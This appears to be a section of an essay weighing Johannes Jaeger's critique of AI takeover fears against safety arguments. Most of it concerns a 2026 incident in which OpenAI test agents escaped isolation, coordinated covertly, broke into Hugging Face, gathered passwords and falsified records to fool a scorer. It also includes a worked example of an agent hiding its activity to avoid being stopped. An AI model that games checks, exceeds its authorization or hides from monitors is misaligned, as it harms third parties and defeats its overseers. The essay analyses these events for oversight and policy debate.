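Jaeger told Sheffield that much of this thinking is a way to "tell a story to rich sponsors". He claimed that the men Epstein funded all worked in the same areas, including universal computation, longevity and mind uploading, and that Thiel and Elon Musk now fund the same people. He gave no figures or documents.

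Public reports confirm part of this account, because they show that rich men funded transhumanism and warnings about AI. In 2019 the *New York Times* reported that an Epstein charity had given $20,000 to the World Transhumanist Association, now called Humanity+. Thiel was an early donor to Yudkowsky's institute, and in 2015 Musk gave $10 million to the Future of Life Institute for research on AI safety. But Epstein's largest gift to Harvard, $6.5 million, went to a program on the mathematics of evolution, which has no obvious connection with uploading. The donations also do not show that Thiel and Musk took over Epstein's researchers.

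In the 39C3 abstract, Jaeger and LJ go further and say that the myth covers up a plan for a "neofeudal" society that would enrich a very small elite at everyone else's expense. Jaeger made a milder claim to Sheffield, saying that many of these people are sincerely deluded and sometimes anxious. The milder claim is easier to believe, because people can profit from a story without having invented it for that purpose.

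Gleiberman, in *Effective Altruism*, also suspects a strategy and calls effective altruism a Trojan horse for transhumanism. In this account, the movement's leaders and funders replaced technological optimism with a concern for safety and existential risk, which made transhumanist aims look humanitarian. That would explain why the same circles fund both the hopes and the fears. But donors who were simply worried about AI would have funded much of the same research.

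Even if all these claims about money were true, the warnings could still be correct. A review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book in Lawfare names three open questions on which the danger depends: how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what will happen before anyone builds the first superhuman system. Knowing who the donors are doesn't help answer any of them. Jaeger has faced the same kind of argument. He told Sheffield that critics accuse him of building a philosophy to suit the world he wants to live in, and he cheerfully agreed, but that doesn't make his biology wrong.

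Money and ideology can still affect which dangers people study and what they count as a disaster. Grba objects that Bostrom's 2002 definition of existential risk puts nuclear holocaust in the same class as a future in which people live sustainably and fairly but make no major technological progress. Only someone who hopes for a posthuman future has much reason to call the second a catastrophe. In this case the hope shapes the fear, as Jaeger says, but people can fear extinction without hoping for a posthuman future.

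Grba also describes how leading developers use the warnings. They speak of the existential danger of AGI and argue that only prominent firms with strong internal controls should be licensed to build it, which in practice means themselves, while they keep their work largely secret. Grba concludes that the preoccupation with existential risk serves the industry, whether or not anyone intends it to. Such licensing probably would serve the leading developers by keeping competitors out, but the ban that Yudkowsky and Soares want would stop those developers too.

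## Human misuse of AI, and whether takeover needs a will

Jaeger expects a good deal of harm from AI, but he thinks people will do the damage themselves, mostly without meaning to.

### Dangers that begin with people

Jaeger told Sheffield that people are giving their agency away to machines that have no judgment and cannot take responsibility. Suppose a bank lets a language model decide who gets a loan. People shaped that decision when they chose the training data, set the target and wrote the prompt. But they are so far removed from the applicant that the decision looks like the machine's own judgment. If it is unfair, the applicant has nobody to argue with, because the model can't take responsibility and the bank's staff can say they only followed it.

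Timaite and Castelle (2025) warn in *Agents without Agency* that talk of "agentic" AI lets companies shift the blame for a product onto the product itself. Drawing on sociology and anthropology, they treat agency as something people attribute to one another, not as a property a thing has on its own. This supports Jaeger's view of responsibility but not his view of biology, since he thinks a bacterium has agency even if nobody attributes any to it.

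Delegation can also put a tool in charge of its user, even if the tool has no will of its own. In discussions of automation, a centaur is a person helped by a machine, pictured as a human head on a strong animal body. Jaeger used the opposite figure, the reverse centaur, which has a horse's head and human legs. The writer Cory Doctorow, who popularized the term, gives the example of a delivery driver whose van has cameras that monitor the driver's eyes. The software controls how the work is done, and the driver is there because the van can't drive itself. Kégl's podcast episode *Johannes Jaeger* (2024) discusses a less visible case, the recommendation systems of social media, which take away some of their users' agency.

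Jaeger complained that nobody can trust machine-written code and research. A model can produce a program or a paper in minutes, while a competent person needs much longer to check either. He cited Brandolini's law, a rule of thumb that nonsense is ten times easier to produce than to expose. As unchecked work piles up, programmers build on code that nobody understands and scientists cite results that nobody has verified, so careful work loses credibility along with the rest. Jaeger said that almost all submissions to computer science conferences now contain invented references. He gave no source, and the claim is hard to believe, but his argument doesn't depend on it.

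He also objects to the speed of deployment. In a complex society, people often can't learn what a change does until they make it and watch the results. If they make ten more changes before the effects of the first appear, they can't tell which one went wrong and may be unable to undo it. Jaeger's examples of unintended harm include climate change and the disruption of society by social media. He says one of the most robust findings of science is that something goes wrong every time people interfere in a complex system. That claim is less useful than his point about pace. It is too sweeping to guide anyone, because it covers the eradication of smallpox as well as the burning of coal.

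Companies have little reason to stop and ask what their products are for, because they would lose ground to competitors that don't. Jaeger blames venture capital, which needs a profit, and describes a race to the bottom in which everybody has to keep moving, even without knowing where they are going. He sees the same pressure in science, where people admire researchers for publishing more papers than he thinks anyone could do well.

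### Jaeger's remedies

Jaeger uses "intelligence augmentation" to mean tools that help people think and choose better but leave the choice to them. For example, a program might point out a shadow on an X-ray, and the doctor would decide what it is. The design should also make it obvious that the tool is not a person. In the 2023 paper, Jaeger quotes Dennett, who thought counterfeiting people was at least as serious as counterfeiting money.

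Jaeger wants people to decide what any new technology is for, then test each step and examine its consequences before taking the next. He says he objects only to rushing, not to going ahead. He also wants public debate to focus on narrow AI, meaning systems without general intelligence. He includes language models in that category, however astonishing their imitations become, so in practice it covers everything on the market.

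Jaeger complicates this advice by predicting that a biology lab could one day produce a real artificial agent, with disastrous results. People would have to treat such an agent as a being, not as a machine. He also told Sheffield that acceleration will produce more and more unintended consequences, which could eventually kill us. In the Vienna talk, he called some of these consequences "existentially threatening". So he accepts that the rush to build AI could end in catastrophe, and rejects only one of the ways that could happen.

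### Pursuing a target without wanting anything

Jaeger rejects the idea that AI could take over on its own because, as he told Sheffield, "there is no self, there is no will, there is no motivation" in the machine. People who fear a takeover can accept this, but they reply that a system can persistently pursue a target and resist correction without wanting anything.

Suppose developers train a program to write software. They give it a task and ten tests, run the code it produces, and use the number of tests passed as its score. In one attempt it tries to solve the task and passes eight tests. In another it finds the file of expected answers and copies them, which passes all ten, so training strengthens the copying. If the developers move the file without changing the scoring, attempts that search for it will score higher than attempts that don't, and training will make the program search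 persistently, regardless of what, if anything, it feels.

Researchers call this reward hacking. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) includes a well-known real case in which a program playing a boat-racing game learned to collect the same targets over and over instead of finishing the race.

For a program to resist correction, it must also be able to predict the results of its actions. Suppose a program scores 1 if it finishes its task and 0 if somebody stops it, and the chance of being stopped is 30%. Its expected score is 0.7. If hiding its activity would reduce that chance to 10% but lower its score by 0.05 because of lost time, its expected score with hiding is 0.9 − 0.05 = 0.85. A program that selects the highest-scoring plan will therefore hide, and it will do so whenever the reduced chance of being stopped adds more to its expected score than the lost time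 subtracts. This is a simple example of Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis. Developers can change the result by deducting enough points for hiding and catching it often enough, but this becomes harder as programs become more capable.

This disagreement stems from two senses of "agency", which Jaeger separates in the 2023 paper, drawing on the philosophers Alvaro Moreno and Matteo Mossio. The first is self-maintenance, in which a living thing keeps itself going by making its own parts. The second is goal-directed behaviour, in which an organism acts on its surroundings in ways that fit the likely effects of its actions. Jaeger stresses that such behaviour needs no thought or intention. A bacterium, for example, swims toward food using simple evolved mechanisms.

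He also grants that algorithms can have purposes, contain models of the physical world, and have some autonomy, since they can select among tasks without human intervention. But because an algorithm's goals come from outside, he writes, it either acts on behalf of a real agent or does not act at all, and he would like people to drop the term "AI agent". This doesn't remove the fear of takeover, because a takeover requires only goal-directed behaviour. If a bacterium can pursue food without intending to, a program can pursue a score in the same way, and knowing who supplied the goal doesn't tell us what the program will do to reach it.

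Jaeger's theory of relevance gives him a better argument. One segment of Kégl's episode is titled "AGI doom only happens in the small world", which suggests that takeover stories depend on a world where every problem is already defined. In the real world, a machine that cannot work out what matters would soon get stuck. On this view the machine is harmless because it is incompetent, and people can observe competence.

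### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, was testing how well its models could exploit security flaws. It ran them as agents, which are models that carry out tasks on their own, and meant to keep them isolated from one another and from the internet. The agents got around both restrictions, and some broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and data.

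METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, sent two investigators, and a third came from the research group Redwood Research. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents had used an unauthorized message board to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the agents joined the attack.

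Their instructions did not ask them to break into another company. Each agent was told to exploit one particular flaw in one particular program, and warned that other approaches would fail. But the test's designers estimate that 30 to 40% of the target programs can't be exploited through the intended flaw. Agents with impossible tasks began looking for ways to cheat, and within hours they had worked out how to produce the right answers. They then assumed that an automatic scorer would also check how they had obtained them. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents attacked the company mainly to learn how this scorer worked, and less to steal answers. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so the attack gained the agents no points.

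The agents behaved like the program that copies out the answer file, but on a far larger scale. Their behavior also fits poorly with the view that such a system would get stuck, since they found their way through unfamiliar networks and divided the work among themselves. However, a computer network is still a digital world, and gaining access to servers falls far short of gaining power over a country.

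Greenblatt (2026) reports, in a summary also titled *Brief independent investigation*, that some agents deliberately ended their own runs so that others could learn about the scorer. An organism rarely gives up its life for information, and Jaeger seems right that these systems have no drive to keep themselves going. But the attack still went ahead. OpenAI found that some agents had stopped working on their own tasks and were gaining access and collecting passwords that might be useful to the group, much as Bostrom's thesis predicts.

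There is less evidence that the agents resisted correction. In about 7% of the records that Wijk and colleagues examined, agents had falsified entries, but the falsifications they saw were small tests meant to fool the scorer. Greenblatt adds that agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive people, and neither finding shows agents fighting against being switched off.

Jaeger has said that people can always pull the plug, and Hugging Face did cut off the agents' access on July 13, two days after the main attack began. But OpenAI did not connect the attack with its own agents until July 20. People can't switch off a system if they don't know it is causing the trouble.

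The investigation had limits. The three researchers spent six days at OpenAI, and the company could redact confidential information. They had to rely on AI to read most of the records. According to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026), one of the models they used had taken part in the attack. The researchers don't believe it deceived them, but they cannot rule it out.

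### Who was responsible

Jaeger could use much of OpenAI's own account to support his case. The company ran the test with reduced safeguards to measure what the models could do, and without the monitors it used elsewhere. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. One of its teams had noticed the unauthorized messages in late May, but the people who handled a related outage in July did not grasp the messages' significance, and the tests resumed. OpenAI had also unintentionally rewarded the main model for similar kinds of cheating during training.

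In later experiments, the instructions and controls that ChatGPT's customers get reduced the tendency to attack infrastructure more than a hundredfold. That strongly supports blaming the people who left those safeguards out. But the safeguards might not have prevented every attack, because OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents at once, and a rare behaviour can still occur in a group that large.

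Jaeger had already given Sheffield his general answer to stories about autonomous agents. He pointed out that on Moltbook, a person has to write each agent's personality into a "soul file", and then everyone marvels at how lifelike the agent is. In this case too, people chose the goal, the training and the computers.

Yet nobody had asked for what followed. OpenAI calls the incident evidence that agents can "take dangerous actions that no human directed". One agent noted in its reasoning that running code on Hugging Face's systems would be unauthorized, and paused. Another agent then posted "GO" on the message board, and the first took this as authorization and continued. Some other agents refused to take part. It is unclear whom the first agent was then acting for, since the order came from another program and the people at OpenAI didn't know about it.

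The incident also counts against a prediction in the 2023 paper, where Jaeger expected algorithms to go on "relying on human beings to mediate their effect on the world" and concluded that an AGI running free outside its prepared environment was extremely unlikely. The agents were not AGI by his definition, but they did leave the environment that OpenAI had prepared, and no person mediated the break-in. He could answer that people had built every server and connection. That is true, but building infrastructure is not the same as mediating what is done with it.

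Both readings can be true. A driver who parks on a hill without setting the brake is to blame when the car rolls away, and we don't need to ask whether the car has a will. Jaeger is right that responsibility works this way. But a rolling car stops when it hits a wall, whereas these agents looked for ways around obstacles. Someone planning for the next incident needs to know that as well as who is to blame.

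Hugging Face was not the only case. Forlini's *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (2026) covers the first reports under OpenAI's new disclosure scheme. Forlini's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026), published in October, covers cases that involved financial, medical and government data. OpenAI rated two of these critical but did not discover or disclose them until months afterwards. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* includes 21 cases from documents that Anthropic, a rival of OpenAI, published about its own models. Such behaviour therefore occurs at more than one company, but these numbers don't measure how common it is because they depend on what companies choose to report.

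Companies don't always disclose incidents voluntarily. OpenAI's agents had also written to several outside websites before the Hugging Face case became public, and the company confirmed this only after Reuters had reported it (Fortune, 2026). Unnamed employees told Reuters that executives had pressed them to keep quiet, while OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured anyone. In a statement included in Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*, the company said that it had long treated misalignment largely as a research question and was now seeing "new types of real-world impact". Jaeger, as well as Timaite and Castelle, would notice that this wording presents misalignment as the cause of the impact and OpenAI as an observer.

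### Shared policies and separate ones

Jaeger and the safety researchers should easily agree on several policies, since both have reason to want slower development, prompt disclosure, and a named person with the authority to stop a system. OpenAI paused part of its training after the attack, and in late August its largest planned run was still on hold while it tested models on a smaller scale. This is close to Jaeger's advice to check each step before taking the next. OpenAI is also training its models to stop or ask for clarification when a task is impossible, which returns the decision to a person, as Jaeger would want.

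Jaeger treats testing as the careful stage before deployment, but the agents attacked Hugging Face during a test. If a model can do damage before anyone releases it, developers need secure test environments and constant monitoring from the start of training. Ajeya Cotra, one of the METR investigators, told Axios that developers can't keep up by improving containment alone, because the agents will be much more capable in six months. She argues that developers also have to change what the models are trying to do. Jaeger says little about that technical work because he regards alignment as a matter of politics and design.

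They also disagree about which systems to discuss. Jaeger would keep the debate on existing AI. The Hugging Face agents were existing AI, so under his rule people could still discuss what happened in July at length. But the rule would not encourage anyone to prepare for agents that are better at the same things, and such preparation takes time. Limiting the capability of future models makes sense to someone who expects them to pursue targets more effectively. Jaeger might support the same limit because it would slow the industry down, but his theory gives him no reason to base it on capability.

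Many of Jaeger's own concerns would remain even if the safety researchers succeeded completely. If a model does exactly what its owner intends, the owner can still use it to dictate a delivery driver's day or fill journals with papers that nobody reads. To prevent that, governments would need labour law, professional standards and rules about who is responsible for automated decisions. Rules written for companies that train large models on computers would probably not apply to the artificial agent that Jaeger expects from a biology lab, so governments would need other rules for it.
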